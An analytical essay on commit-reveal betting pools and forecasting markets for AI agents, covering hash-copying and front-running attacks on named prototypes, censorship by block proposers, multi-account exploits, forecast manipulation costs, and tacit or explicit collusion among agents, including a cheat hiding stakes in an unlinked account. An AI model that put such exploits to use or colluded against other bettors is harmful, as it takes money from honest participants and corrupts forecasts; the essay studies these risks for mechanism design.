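Losers in this design have no reason to reveal their bets, because their money is already gone and revealing would only cost them a transaction fee. The contract can still calculate the payouts, since it records the total of the locked stakes and can treat every unrevealed bet as a loser. However, it has to wait until the reveal period ends before it pays anyone. Suppose the pool holds $1,100 and the first winner to reveal has staked $100. If the contract paid immediately, using only the winning bets revealed so far,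 that bettor would receive the entire pool.

The damage to the forecast is greater, because while betting is open observers can see how much each account has staked but not on which side. They can estimate the forecast only after the verdict, when the outcome is already known, by adding up the winning bets. That total may be too low, because the unopened bets may include some from winners who crashed or missed the deadline. If $550 of the $1,100 staked is revealed as winning bets, the market's forecast for that outcome was at least 50%, but its exact value is unknown.

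### Copying a bet without reading it

Hiding a bet does not always stop others from copying it. Suppose the commitment is

c = H(side, stake, salt)

and a rival sees c on the blockchain. The rival cannot tell what it contains, but can submit the same c from its own account. After the deadline the original bettor reveals the side, the stake and the salt. The rival then submits the same three values. They match the hash stored under the rival's account, so the contract accepts them.

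The rival now holds the same bet without doing any research. The copy cuts the original bettor's profit, just as a copy in an open pool would. If the market collects stakes only at the reveal, the rival can profit even more by copying every hash it sees and paying only for the bets that turn out to be right.

The remedy is to put the bettor's address into the hash:

c = H(address, side, stake, salt)

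The contract computes the hash using the address of whoever opens the bet, so the rival's opening produces a different hash and fails. *Rock Paper Scissors* (2025), from a CodeHawks contest to find flaws in a practice contract, recommends this change to a game that hashed only the move and the salt. A player could always force a draw by copying the opponent's hash. The judge accepted another CodeHawks entry on the same flaw as medium severity. Rejecting repeated hashes would be a worse fix, because an attacker who saw a commitment on its way to the blockchain could submit it first and get the original rejected.

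It is unclear whether Foresight Arena, the forecasting contest for AI agents, is open to this attack. The hash that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov specify does not include the agent's address. The signed message carrying the hash names the agent, but a rival could copy the hash into its own message. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do not specify whether the contract rejects repeated hashes. If it doesn't, and has no other safeguard, a rival could match the best agent's score in a round without making a forecast.

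Markets that let winners collect from any account carry a bigger risk. In Chainlink's *Wraith*, a test-network prototype, the hash covers the market, the side, the amount and two secret values. A winner collects by submitting the secret values to the claims contract from any wallet. A bot that sees this transaction before it enters a block could submit the same values from its own wallet and take the whole $183.33, unless the contract ties the claim to a recipient. The project's published description doesn't mention such a check. It says that claiming from a fresh wallet separates the winner's identity from the bet, but once the secret values are public, anyone can recompute the hash and find the matching deposit. A zero-knowledge proof tied to the receiving wallet could solve both problems, because the winner could prove they know the secret values without revealing them.

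Even if the hash includes the sender's address, a bot can copy someone's content when a contract accepts a commitment and its opening in the same transaction. *Front Running Prevention in Contracts with a Proof Submission* shows how the bot could read an opening that is still waiting to enter a block, then make and open its own commitment to the same content in a single transaction. The paper proposes requiring a delay between the two steps. A pool already has that delay if it stops taking commitments before it allows any openings.

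### Guessing a bet from the deposit

Locked stakes reduce privacy, because money that moves on a public blockchain is normally visible. In mask-prediction, anyone can see how much each account has staked. Only the side is secret, and other clues can reveal it. Suppose one account has put $600 into a $1,000 pool, and its betting history makes an observer 80% sure that it backed Yes. If the observer expects the other $400 to split evenly, the expected Yes total is 0.8 × 600 + 200, or $680, which is 68% of the pool. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 60% would then consider betting on No.

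Alpos and colleagues list further clues. In a market where prices move, the time of a bid can reveal its value, and a bidder's identity can suggest how much they are likely to offer. It also helps to know whether anyone else has bid, because a sole bidder can safely offer very little. Similar clues exist in a pool, where an account that commits two minutes after a forecast of heavy rain has probably bet on Yes. If the same owner buys Yes contracts at that moment on an open market such as Polymarket, the hash in the pool hides very little.

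Publishing running totals can reveal bets that were meant to be secret. Chainlink's *VeritasX* presents a prototype in which users place bets through private transfers and the public sees only the total for each side. But the software updates those totals as it processes each bet. If the Yes total goes from $500 to $600, observers can tell that someone just bet $100 on Yes. They may not learn who it was, but they can copy the bet. Updating the totals in batches would make individual bets harder to identify, and waiting until betting closes to publish them would prevent this copying.

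A bettor can disguise the size of a bet by locking more than the stake and getting the excess back at the reveal. But the bettor has to lock $1,000 to make a $100 bet look like anything up to $1,000. Vyper's example contract lets bidders mark a bid as fake inside the hash, so some of the visible deposits are decoys. In Zhu's auction, a deposit looks like an ordinary transfer to an ordinary account.

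Alpos and colleagues go further. Each user makes one fixed deposit that covers many auctions, and later proves in zero knowledge that some registered deposit backs a bid, without showing which. On a laptop, generating this proof took between 47 and 159 milliseconds, depending on the number of registered users. The deposit has to be large, because a user could leave several bids unopened before the system froze the money. If up to n auctions run at once and withholding a bid should cost at least u, the deposit must be at least

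(3n − 1) × u

With ten auctions at once and a penalty of $83.33, that comes to $2,416.67. A pool would also have to lock the stakes, because its losers must pay, while a losing bidder in an auction owes nothing.

The anonymity also depends on the network that carries the messages. Alpos and colleagues assume a channel that hides the sender and delivers within a fixed time, but acknowledge that no existing system does both with little delay. If only one auction is open, everyone knows which auction a new bid belongs to. A small pool for AI agents would probably have this problem most of the time.

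### Delaying a rival's transaction

A commitment or an opening counts only if it gets into a block before the deadline. On Ethereum, a new block is due every 12 seconds, and a single participant, the proposer, decides what goes into it. A proposer who has a bet in the pool can leave out other people's transactions.

Leaving out a rival's transaction is most profitable during the reveal period, because the proposer can read an opening while it waits for a block. Suppose the pool holds $1,100, with $600 on Yes, and it has rained, so Yes wins. The proposer has $250 on Yes and expects $458.33. A rival's opening of a $100 Yes bet arrives just before the deadline, and the proposer leaves it out of the block. If the stakes are locked, the rival's $100 stays in the pool but no longer counts as a winning bet. The remaining $500 on Yes shares $1,100, and the proposer receives $550, a gain of $91.67.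 If bettors pay only when they reveal, as in ShadowMarket, the rival's $100 never enters the pool. The remaining winners then share $1,000, and the proposer gains only $41.67.

Locking the stakes thus makes withholding one's own bet unprofitable but more than doubles the reward for blocking somebody else's. Refunding unopened bets would remove the extra reward but bring back the free choice between Yes and No. Encrypting the bets for a committee, as wizicer's prototype does, avoids this conflict because the bettors have nothing to open. The committee then has to post its results on time, however.

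Revealing early is an easy defence. If an attacker proposes a random 10% of blocks, a bettor who waits for the last possible block has a 10% chance that the attacker proposes it and can leave the reveal out. To stop a reveal sent two minutes earlier, the attacker would need to propose ten blocks in a row, a chance of one in ten billion. Someone who controlled half the blocks would succeed about once in a thousand times. When stakes are locked, a reveal period of several hours has little downside for bettors except the wait. *Prediction Royale* (Kumar) allows just 60 seconds in a game built on a test version of Arbitrum, a network where one operator normally orders all transactions. A brief outage or a dishonest operator could keep a reveal out for the entire minute.

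Blocking a commitment is less rewarding because the attacker cannot see which side the bet is on. It gains little on average unless the deposit or the timing gives the side away. Agents that wait for the latest news are still easy to shut out. By default, the reference agent for Foresight Arena starts its costly research only when a round is within 600 seconds of the commit deadline, so the research, the signature and any network delay must all fit within ten minutes.

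Alpos and colleagues describe an attack that even a rule against leaving out transactions may not stop. A proposer puts its own bid into one block and then fails to produce the last block before the deadline, so no block is left to include other people's bids in time. To prevent this, their protocol has a committee certify when each bid was made and several other participants list the bids that the next block must take into account. In their comparison, none of the six earlier protocols guarantees that every bid made on time counts and every late one is rejected.

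The new guarantee covers bids sent a few seconds before the deadline. It holds only if most of the time-keepers and at least one of the list-makers are honest. It also requires a change to the blockchain's rules for accepting blocks, so a betting pool's developer cannot add it alone. So far, Alpos and colleagues have published security proofs and speed tests of the cryptography, but no results from a working auction. Their design posts only the winning bid to the blockchain, while a pool has to count every bet.

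### One owner, many accounts

Under the parimutuel formula, splitting a stake among several accounts gains an agent nothing by itself. Ten winning bets of $10 receive

10 × (10 × 1,100 / 600) = $183.33

which is what a single bet of $100 receives, and the agent has paid ten transaction fees instead of one. Extra accounts pay off only where a rule gives each account something that doesn't depend on its stake.

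An agent can get around a betting limit by opening several accounts. If a pool allows $20 per account so that no one can dominate it, an agent with five accounts can bet $100. Sign-up bonuses are more lucrative. Suppose every new account gets a free $5 bet, and an agent opens ten accounts and uses five to bet on each side of the $500/$500 pool. The pool then holds $1,050, with $525 on the winning side, and the agent collects $50 whichever side wins.

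Prizes for rank have a similar effect. In Kumar's game, players predict whether a price will go up or down, the worst drop out after each round, and the top three share the pot 70/20/10. Three rounds have eight possible sequences of results, so an agent with eight accounts can cover them all and be sure that one account is right in every round. It has to pay eight stakes, so its profit depends on how many other players there are and how the game breaks ties.

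Reputation is easier to fake, because anyone can register several accounts and advertise only the one with the best record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that Foresight Arena's permanent record cannot be "selectively reported", but that is true only within a single account. If a developer runs 20 agents that are no better than the market, their results are independent, and the test for skill has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one agent looks skilled is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

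Votes are the most dangerous thing to hand out by account. If each account gets one vote on how a market settles, someone with six accounts can outvote five honest agents and decide who gets the pool. Weighting votes by stake removes the benefit of splitting money across accounts, but it gives richer agents more say.

Designers can charge for identities or try to verify them. The system of Alpos and colleagues allows one bid per deposit in each auction, so a second identity requires a second deposit. Zireaelst's commit-reveal prototype in *Mirage Market* tries to verify identities with World ID, a service meant to give each person only one. In a market for AI agents, such a check has to apply to the owner, since one person can run any number of agents. It also does not detect a verified person acting for somebody else. If people will rent out their identities for $5 each, a $20 betting limit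 per identity stops an agent from betting more only when the agent expects to make less than $5 from another $20 bet.

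## Can an agent distort the forecast or exploit other bettors through its bets alone?

An agent can follow every rule of a pool and still take money from other bettors by choosing when and how much to bet. It can also accept a loss in the pool to produce a false forecast, if that forecast earns it more elsewhere. Hiding the bets makes it harder to exploit other bettors, but also stops them from correcting a false forecast.

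### Waiting until the last moment

Suppose an agent has a private weather feed that makes rain look likely. If it bets on Yes early in an open pool, other bettors see the implied probability rise, guess that someone has private information, and bet on Yes too. Their bets lower the agent's payout, and it gains nothing from betting early. *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models this with many small bettors who each have some private information. Under fairly general conditions, they all wait until the final round to bet.

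They also show that large bettors who share the same information bet early instead, because they have no secret to protect and whoever bets first takes profit that the others would have taken. Suppose two agents both put Yes at 60% and the pool holds $500 on each side. If they bet at the same time, each does best to stake about $80, for an expected profit of $4.38. If one goes first, it stakes about $116, which worsens the odds, so the other stakes only $64. The first agent's expected profit is then $4.80 and the second's is $2.65.

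Agents that run on the same model and read the same public news would therefore tend to bet early if their bets are large enough to move the odds. An agent with its own source of data would tend to wait.

Bettors on Japanese horse races place much of their money late. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, studied about 63,000 races run by the Japan Racing Association from 2004 to 2023, using odds recorded at roughly five-minute intervals up to the close. In a typical race, bettors had placed only a quarter of the total money by 20 minutes before the start, and they placed nearly half of the total in the last five minutes.

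The late bettors were better informed. Hanyu and colleagues compared horses whose final odds were similar but had moved differently before the race. If a horse's odds had fallen by 10% in the last five minutes, a 100-yen bet on it returned about 3.4 yen more on average than if its odds had not moved. Changes earlier in the half-hour before the race had little or no link with returns. But bettors could not have used the late changes to pick winners, because they learn the final odds only after betting closes.

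Hanyu and colleagues compared early and late bettors by treating all the money bet in the last five minutes as one portfolio and all the money bet before then as another. The association keeps 20% of the pool, so a portfolio breaks even only if the share it put on the winning horse is 25% larger than the whole pool's share. If the pool had 10% on the winner, for example, the portfolio needed 12.5%. The late portfolio made a profit in 5.4% of races and the early one in 3.9%. The pool as a whole pays back 80 yen per 100 bet. The late portfolio returned more than that in 52% of races and the early one in 45%.

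These advantages are modest, but they are averages over half the money in the pool, and most of that money probably came from people with no special information. The data contain no individual betting records, so a few skilled bettors may have done far better than the late portfolio.

### Large and automated bettors

Computerised betting firms at racetracks are the closest working example of automated agents in parimutuel pools. Bayraktar and Munk (2016) describe firms with very large budgets that can bet faster than ordinary customers and presumably forecast better. Some racing organisers have banned them at times, fearing that they drive ordinary bettors away.

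In Japan, a program that bets online can react to money that came in through slower channels, because those channels close first. The main online service accepts bets until one minute before the race, while betting windows at the racecourse close a minute earlier and telephone betting closes four minutes earlier. But the Japanese data don't show which bets came from programs, and Bayraktar and Munk's paper is a mathematical model, so neither shows how much these firms earn from other bettors.

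In the model, one large bettor faces a crowd of people who are each too small to move the odds. If A is the crowd's money on the large bettor's preferred side, B the money on the other side, q its estimate of the probability and κ the fraction of the pool paid out to winners, its best stake is

√(κq × A × B / (1 − κq)) − A

or its whole budget if that is smaller. With $500 on each side, q at 60% and no fee, this gives the $112 stake from the first section. With the Japanese fee, κ is 0.8 and the formula gives a negative number, which means that the agent shouldn't bet at all. It would have to put Yes above 62.5% before a bet was worthwhile. A fee of this size would keep out agents that have only a small forecasting advantage.

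A large bettor can hurt or help the crowd, depending partly on how accurate its estimate is. In one of Bayraktar and Munk's examples, the large bettor correctly estimates an outcome's chance at 90%, and its bets increase the crowd's losses when the fee is low. In another, it estimates 57% when the true chance is 47%, so it bets on the wrong side and the crowd does better than it would without the large bettor. Bayraktar and Munk's model assumes that all the players know how wealth and opinions are distributed across the crowd, which is much more than a real agent would know.

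### What sealing takes away

Sealed bids prevent an agent from gaining an advantage by betting last, after seeing everyone's stakes, or from deterring a rival with a large early bet. Unable to see each other's stakes, the two agents above would each stake about $80, and neither would earn the extra profit from going first. This assumes that the bids stay secret and that visible deposits don't reveal too much about them.

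An agent can still gain by waiting for news. One that commits its bet a minute before the deadline can use a newer weather forecast than one that committed in the morning. Better data, better models and larger budgets still help. So does experience, because an agent that has watched hundreds of similar pools will probably guess A and B better than a newcomer.

Sealing can also make a forecast less accurate even when nobody is manipulating it. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that when displayed odds lag behind the betting, informed bets placed during the lag are effectively simultaneous. In a sealed pool the lag lasts for the whole betting period, so no bettor can learn from the others. The final split therefore reflects many separate guesses and gives too little weight to their agreement.

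One of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples shows how large this effect can be. Suppose casual bettors put $500 on each side and many small informed bettors have another $500 between them. When Yes is the true outcome, the informed bettors' private estimates of Yes average 67%. With no fee, they bet about $328 on Yes and $86 on No, and keep the rest. The implied probability is then 58.6%, which is far too low even though nobody has manipulated it. Anyone who knew how these bettors behave could tell from the split that Yes was almost certain, but by then it would be too late to bet.

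### The price of a false forecast

An agent might also want the forecast itself to be wrong. It might hold Yes contracts on another market and hope to sell them at a higher price, or want to influence someone who makes decisions based on the pool. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% and the pool correctly has $500 on each side. To raise the implied probability to 60%, the agent must bet $250 on Yes, which brings the Yes side to $750 out of $1,250.

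If Yes wins, the agent collects $416.67, a profit of $166.67. If No wins, it loses $250. Its average loss is $41.67. In general, moving a pool of size T from p to a higher target r requires a stake of

x = T × (r − p) / (1 − r)

and if p is the true chance, the average loss is x × (1 − p/r). The cost rises quickly as the target moves further from the truth:

| Target for Yes | Stake needed | Average loss |
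|---|---|---|
| 55% | $111 | $10 |
| 60% | $250 | $42 |
| 70% | $667 | $190 |
| 90% | $4,000 | $1,778 |

The required bet and the average loss both grow in proportion to the pool. In a $100,000 pool, moving the forecast to 60% takes a $25,000 bet and loses $4,167 on average. In the small pool, an agent holding 1,000 Yes contracts elsewhere would recover its average loss if the false forecast let it sell each contract for 4.2 cents more.

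The honest Yes bettors lose more than the manipulator does. They had fair odds before the $250 bet, but now lose a combined $83.33 on average. The No bettors gain $125, the sum of the manipulator's loss and the honest Yes bettors' loss.

In an open pool, other agents can profit by correcting the forecast. If the forecast is 60% and an agent believes the true probability is 50%, it does best by betting about $112 on No, which lowers the forecast to 55%. A second agent with the same belief would lower it to about 53%, and more agents would bring it closer to 50%. The correction also makes the attack cheaper, because money on No improves the odds on Yes. After one agent's counter-bet, the manipulator's average loss falls from $41.67 to $22.94, but the forecast ends up only half as far from 50% as the manipulator wanted.

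This works only if the manipulator bets early enough for others to react. In an open pool, the manipulator can prevent a reaction by betting at the last second. In a sealed pool, others can't react no matter when the manipulator bets, because nobody sees the $250 before the pool closes.

However, the attack on a sealed pool is useful only if the totals are published before the event and somebody acts on them. In a design like mask-prediction, where bettors reveal their bets after the verdict, a false forecast comes too late to mislead anyone about the outcome.

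### Can manipulators make a market more accurate?

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make market prices more accurate. According to the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, a manipulator's trades contain no information about the event, so better-informed traders can make money from them. More people then find it worthwhile to become informed, which makes the price more accurate on average. This argument depends on other traders changing what they do because they expect manipulation. If their trades stay the same, a manipulator that buys more still pushes the price up.

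Hanson and Oprea adapt a standard finance model in which informed and uninformed traders submit orders together and a dealer sets the price after seeing the combined order. They add a manipulator who also wants the price to be close to a private target. If the others don't know the target, its average value doesn't affect the price, because the price already allows for the push they expect. More uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate, because it makes informed trading more profitable.

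The argument still holds when bets are hidden, because the informed traders in such a model don't see the manipulator's order either. Suppose everyone expects a manipulator to add $250 to one side of the $500/$500 pool but cannot tell which. An agent whose research shows that Yes is certain to win can expect $1.67 per dollar bet if the manipulator backs Yes and $2.50 if it backs No. The average is $2.08, compared with $2 in a pool without a manipulator, so the reward for research is higher.

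But a parimutuel pool has no dealer to adjust the forecast. Even if everyone knows that a manipulator will add $250 to Yes, the implied probability will still be 60% unless somebody bets against the manipulator. An agent could bet $112 on No in advance. On average, it would gain $12.63 if the manipulator bets and lose $10.31 if not, so a bet of that size is profitable only if the agent is at least about 45% sure of the attack.

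An agent that doesn't know the direction of the distortion can bet on both sides. With no fee, it does best by betting about $612 on each, which again earns $12.63 on average and brings a 60% forecast down to 55%. The $112 counter-bet in an open pool has the same result, but betting on both sides ties up about eleven times as much money. It is also unprofitable if the organiser charges 4% or more, because the fee applies to both bets and exceeds the gain on even the smallest pair. In an open pool with a 4% fee, an agent that could see the distortion would still bet about $88 against it.

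Hanson and Oprea's argument is therefore weaker in a sealed pool, but part of it still holds. If manipulators turn up regularly, agents have more reason to research the questions, and the forecasts may improve over many pools. This doesn't help against a single attack on a small, new pool, because nobody has learned to expect it and nobody can respond before the close.

### Experiments on real markets

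Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested how an open pool responds to large bets by placing bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelling them. He compared each horse with another in the same race with similar odds beforehand. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew in slightly more money for the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Some bettors seem to have treated the large bets as information and others did not.

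A bettor who can cancel a bet can use it to mislead others without risking money. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that racetracks normally forbid cancellations partly to prevent manipulation, and an open pool for AI agents would need the same rule. Sealing bets also prevents this, because other bettors can't see a false bet while they still have time to follow it.

Rhode and Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked Iowa Electronic Markets on the 2000 US presidential election. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. With so few bets and only two markets, the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

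In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users trade with a currency that, at the time, they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought No in the second until it fell by five, and left the third alone.

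The bets opened a ten-point price gap between the Yes and No groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so each bet was still shifting the price by nearly three points on average. Each bet cost at most 200 units of the site's currency, worth $2, because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets in which the move would have cost more.

Bots do much of the trading on Manifold and try to exploit wrong prices, but they left more than half of the distortion in place. Many of the markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. After a week, prices had moved 33% of the way back in the half of markets with more traders, compared with 17% in the other half.

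The result may not depend on play money. In a follow-up from December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi spent an average of $15.72 per market to move prices by four points in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. The gap between the groups shrank, but prices in the Yes group were still higher on average on each of the six days with complete data.

They explain the lasting effect by noting that traders have limited money, dislike risk, and may treat the new price as evidence. In their simulation of a market with 11 traders, a push from 50% to 55% faded by only about 40%, even though these traders never changed their beliefs. When the simulated traders fully adopted the market price as their own estimate, the push didn't fade at all. This may also explain why Camerer's result differed. Racegoers see many similar races and may largely agree on what the odds should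 be, whereas traders on an unusual political question have less information on which to base an estimate.

None of these experiments used sealed bets. In a sealed pool, bettors cannot see a manipulator's bets, so they can neither mistake them for evidence nor move the price back in response. A five-point push would therefore reach the final forecast in full unless somebody had bet against it in advance. Readers can still compare the forecast with another source. On Manifold, prices moved back by 47% within a week when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and by 23% when it didn't. The difference is only weakly significant, but it suggests that people should check a sealed pool's forecast against an open market, if one exists, before acting on it.

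## When does collusion pay, and does hiding the bets prevent it?

When agents have the same information, each dollar that one of them stakes on Yes reduces what the others collect if Yes wins, so the group would earn more if every agent bet less.

Collusion is explicit when agents agree on what to bet, either in messages to each other or through someone who instructs them all. Tacit collusion involves no agreement. Each agent bets less only because it expects its rivals to respond if it bets more, so banning messages would not stop tacit collusion. Agents that place the same bet because they run on the same model are not colluding if each bets the amount that is best for itself. An owner with several accounts doesn't need to collude, since it can choose the total amount they bet.

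### What two agents gain by betting less

Suppose outsiders have staked a on Yes and b on No. Some informed agents know that the chance of Yes is p, and together they stake X on it. If Yes wins, they take a share X/(a + X) of the losing stakes, b. If No wins, they lose X. Their average profit is therefore

X × [p × b / (a + X) − (1 − p)]

The term in brackets is the profit per dollar, which shrinks as X grows. The agents can make money only because the outsiders have bet at the wrong odds. *The Timing of Bets and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) describes a similar situation, in which informed bettors profit at the expense of people who bet for fun.

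Let a and b be $500 each, let p be 80%, and ignore fees. The profit per dollar is then 400/(500 + X) − 0.2. If there are two informed agents and one expects the other to stake y, its own best stake is

√(2,000 × (500 + y)) − (500 + y)

This is the formula for a large bettor from the previous section, with the rival's money counted as part of the Yes side. If y is $433, the formula also gives $433. When both agents stake that amount, neither can earn more by changing only its own stake, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each earns 9.28 cents per dollar staked, or $40.19. The Yes side holds $1,366 of the $1,866 in the pool, so the forecast is 73.2%.

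A cartel would set X at $500, which maximises the combined profit. Each agent then stakes $250 and earns $50. The Yes side holds $1,000 out of $1,500, and the forecast falls to 66.7%, more than 13 points below the true chance.

Ottaviani and Sørensen compare pool betting with Cournot oligopoly, a model in which a few producers each decide how much to make and their combined output sets the price. Bettors in a pool collude by staking less, as producers in that model do by making less.

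Collusion comes at the expense of the outsiders who backed No. Their average loss rises from $126.79 when the agents compete to $200 when the agents collude, because they can win less of the agents' money if the result is No. The average profit of outsiders who backed Yes rises from $46.41 to $100, a bigger increase than the cartel's, so they would have no reason to complain.

### Why a member would cheat

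At the cartel's stakes, one more dollar on Yes earns 20 cents on average. It also worsens the odds on the $500 already staked, which costs each member 10 cents. The agent that adds the dollar gains 10 cents and its partner loses 10 cents, so each agent has an incentive to bet more than its share.

If one agent sticks to the agreed $250, the other can profit most by cheating and staking about $475. The cheat then earns $60.10, while its partner's profit drops to $31.65. In a single round with no way to enforce the agreement, both agents should expect this and go back to staking $433.

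The agreement can hold if the agents meet again and again. Suppose each of them cooperates until somebody cheats and then competes in every later round. This threat is credible because competing is a Nash equilibrium, so once one agent competes, the other does best to compete too. A cheat gains $10.10 in the current round and loses $9.81 in each round after it. If an agent values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, cheating doesn't pay as long as

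10.10 ≤ 9.81 × δ / (1 − δ)

which gives a δ of 0.51 or more. For software that bets every few minutes, interest over the interval is negligible, so δ is mostly the chance that the same agents will meet in another such round. If they all know which round is the last, the threat fails in that round, and then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. The calculation shows only that restraint can be worthwhile. Whether AI agents arrive at it without instructions is a matter for experiments.

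A larger group of informed agents has more to gain from colluding but finds it harder to maintain the agreement. In the table, the full cartel always stakes $500 in total, which gives a forecast of 66.7%.

| Informed agents | Forecast if they compete | Profit each if they compete | Profit each in a cartel | Profit for a lone cheat | Lowest δ at which the cartel holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.2% | $40.19 | $50.00 | $60.10 | 0.51 |
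| 5 | 77.4% | $8.04 | $20.00 | $43.34 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 78.8% | $2.13 | $10.00 | $38.64 | 0.78 |

Competition among ten agents removes most of the profit and brings the forecast close to 80%. Bayraktar and Munk cite a similar result by Thrall. When bettors share the same beliefs and bet one after another, their profits tend to zero as the number of bettors grows.

Leaving even one informed agent out of a cartel can eliminate the gain from collusion. Three competing agents earn $20.38 each. If two of them form a cartel and the third knows it, the pool works as if there were only two bettors. The cartel and the third agent each earn $40.19, so each cartel member gets $20.10, slightly less than by competing. If the third agent doesn't know and keeps staking $350, each cartel member earns $24.26. A partial cartel can therefore depend on secrecy, and a sealed pool hides it at least until the bets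 are revealed.

### How sealing affects a cartel

In an open pool, an agent that overbets early gives its partner time to respond. If the partner always bets last, the cheat's best option is to stake about $574. The partner then stakes about $392, and the cheat earns about $42, less than the $50 it would have earned by cooperating. Cheating therefore pays only if the extra money goes in at the last second. In a sealed pool, the partner can't see the bets until betting closes, so the cheat can overbet at any time and earn $60.10.

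Hiding the bets therefore makes a cartel harder to sustain within a single round. Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2008), in *Parimutuel betting under asymmetric information*, also find that simple pools with simultaneous bets always have an equilibrium in which every bettor follows its own private information, so honest betting can be stable when bets are sealed. However, an honest equilibrium in one round doesn't rule out a collusive one across many rounds.

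Over many rounds, a public reveal helps the cartel because members can check that everyone kept to $250 and punish a cheat in the next round. The threshold of 0.51 assumes that they can do this. Because the commitments are binding, the revealed bets are more trustworthy than a partner's word.

A cheat can get round this by staking $250 from its known account and another $225 from an account nobody connects with it. Its partner then sees only that outsiders seem to have bet more than usual on Yes.

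Publishing the bets later would weaken the threat of punishment. If members find out about cheating only after ten rounds, a cheat can collect its extra $10.10 ten times before the punishment starts, and the cartel holds only if δ is at least 0.93. Agents that expect to meet in hundreds of rounds easily satisfy that condition, so a short delay would do little to prevent collusion.

Colluding members find it harder to monitor each other when a pool publishes only the totals, provided that deposits and payouts don't reveal individual stakes. Suppose the outsiders' money on Yes follows a bell curve from round to round, with a mean of $500 and a standard deviation of $100. The members expect a total of $1,000 on Yes if everyone complies and about $1,225 if one of them cheats. If they treat any total above $1,150 as cheating, they catch 77% of cheating rounds but raise a false alarm in 7% of honest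 ones. With a standard deviation of $300, they would catch 60% and raise a false alarm in 31%.

If each alarm ended the cartel for good, a cartel whose members never cheated would last about 15 rounds in the first case and three in the second. The members would probably switch to temporary punishments, which do less damage after a false alarm but also deter cheating less. Members might also cheat by smaller amounts, which are harder to tell from noise. Running a cartel this way should be hardest in small pools with irregular outside betting.

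The members can avoid the problem by showing each other their bets. An agent that has published a hash can privately send its partner the side, the stake and the salt, and the partner can recompute the hash to check them. If the pool uses public-key encryption, the agent can disclose its bet and the random number it used, and the partner can encrypt the bet again and compare the results. The pool relies on this cryptography to fix each bet, so an agent can't pass off a different bet to its partner. The cartel therefore recovers its full record of members' bets without revealing anything to the public.

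Designers of electronic voting have long worked on the equivalent problem, since voters who can prove how they voted can sell their votes. They call a system receipt-free if it gives voters no such proof. One approach lets voters secretly replace a vote, so that an old receipt shows what they once submitted but not whether it still counts. A betting pool could do the same, but some party would have to know which bet counts, and bettors would have to trust that party. Even a receipt-free pool would not stop an agent from colluding if it is willing to trust its partners without proof.

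### Collusion when the market pays for accuracy

Some markets for forecasts pay according to how accurate each participant was, instead of sharing a pool among those who picked the winning side. The usual measure is a quadratic score. An agent that forecasts a chance q of rain scores

1 − (1 − q)² if it rains, and 1 − q² if it stays dry

This scoring rule rewards honesty. An agent that believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.79 if it reports 70%, and 0.70 if it exaggerates to 100%. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if reporting one's true belief always gives a higher expected score than any other report.

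Strictly proper scoring rules make honest reporting the best strategy only for agents acting alone. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If they report honestly, their scores add up to 2.38 if it rains and 1.78 if it stays dry. If all three report their average, 60%, the totals are 2.52 and 1.92. They gain 0.14 whether or not it rains, and can split it so that each is better off. Any common report between about 55% and 64% would also guarantee a gain.

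The gain comes from the squares in the formula, which penalise one large error more than several small ones. When the three experts all report their average forecast, their combined gain is the sum of the squared distances between their original forecasts and that average, or 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. Chun and Shachter (2012) show in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so two agents at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two at 40% and 60%. They also prove that every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events lets a coalition gain this way whenever its members disagree.

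The same trick works in contests where participants put up their own money. In weighted-score wagering, each one wins or loses

wager × (own score − average score of all participants)

with the average weighted by the size of the wagers. These payments sum to zero, so the organiser doesn't have to add anything. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) proposes combining the forecasts of language models with a mechanism built on this rule.

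Suppose the three agents above wager $100 each against three others who also wager $100 each and forecast 50%. By reporting 60%, the coalition gains half of 0.14 × $100, or $7, from the other three, whether or not it rains. It gains only half because it holds half the wagers, so half of any improvement in its scores goes into the average it has to beat. If all six agents joined, the coalition would gain nothing, because there would be no outsiders to lose money to it. Chun and Shachter calculate that, in a large market with equal wagers, a coalition's total gain is largest when it holds half the money.

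The members of a coalition might not know they are in one. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts from its users and promises to pay each user what their own forecast would have earned. The portal instead submits the average forecast on behalf of every user and keeps the difference between what it receives and what it pays out, which is $7 in this example. It needs no knowledge of the weather to do this. A service that places forecasts on behalf of many AI agents could do the same.

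This kind of collusion damages the forecast less than the cartel in the pool does. The three agents' average report is 60% whether or not they collude, so someone who needs only the average still gets the right number. But collusion hides that one agent was at 90% and another at 40%, so users of the forecast cannot tell which agent to trust next time.

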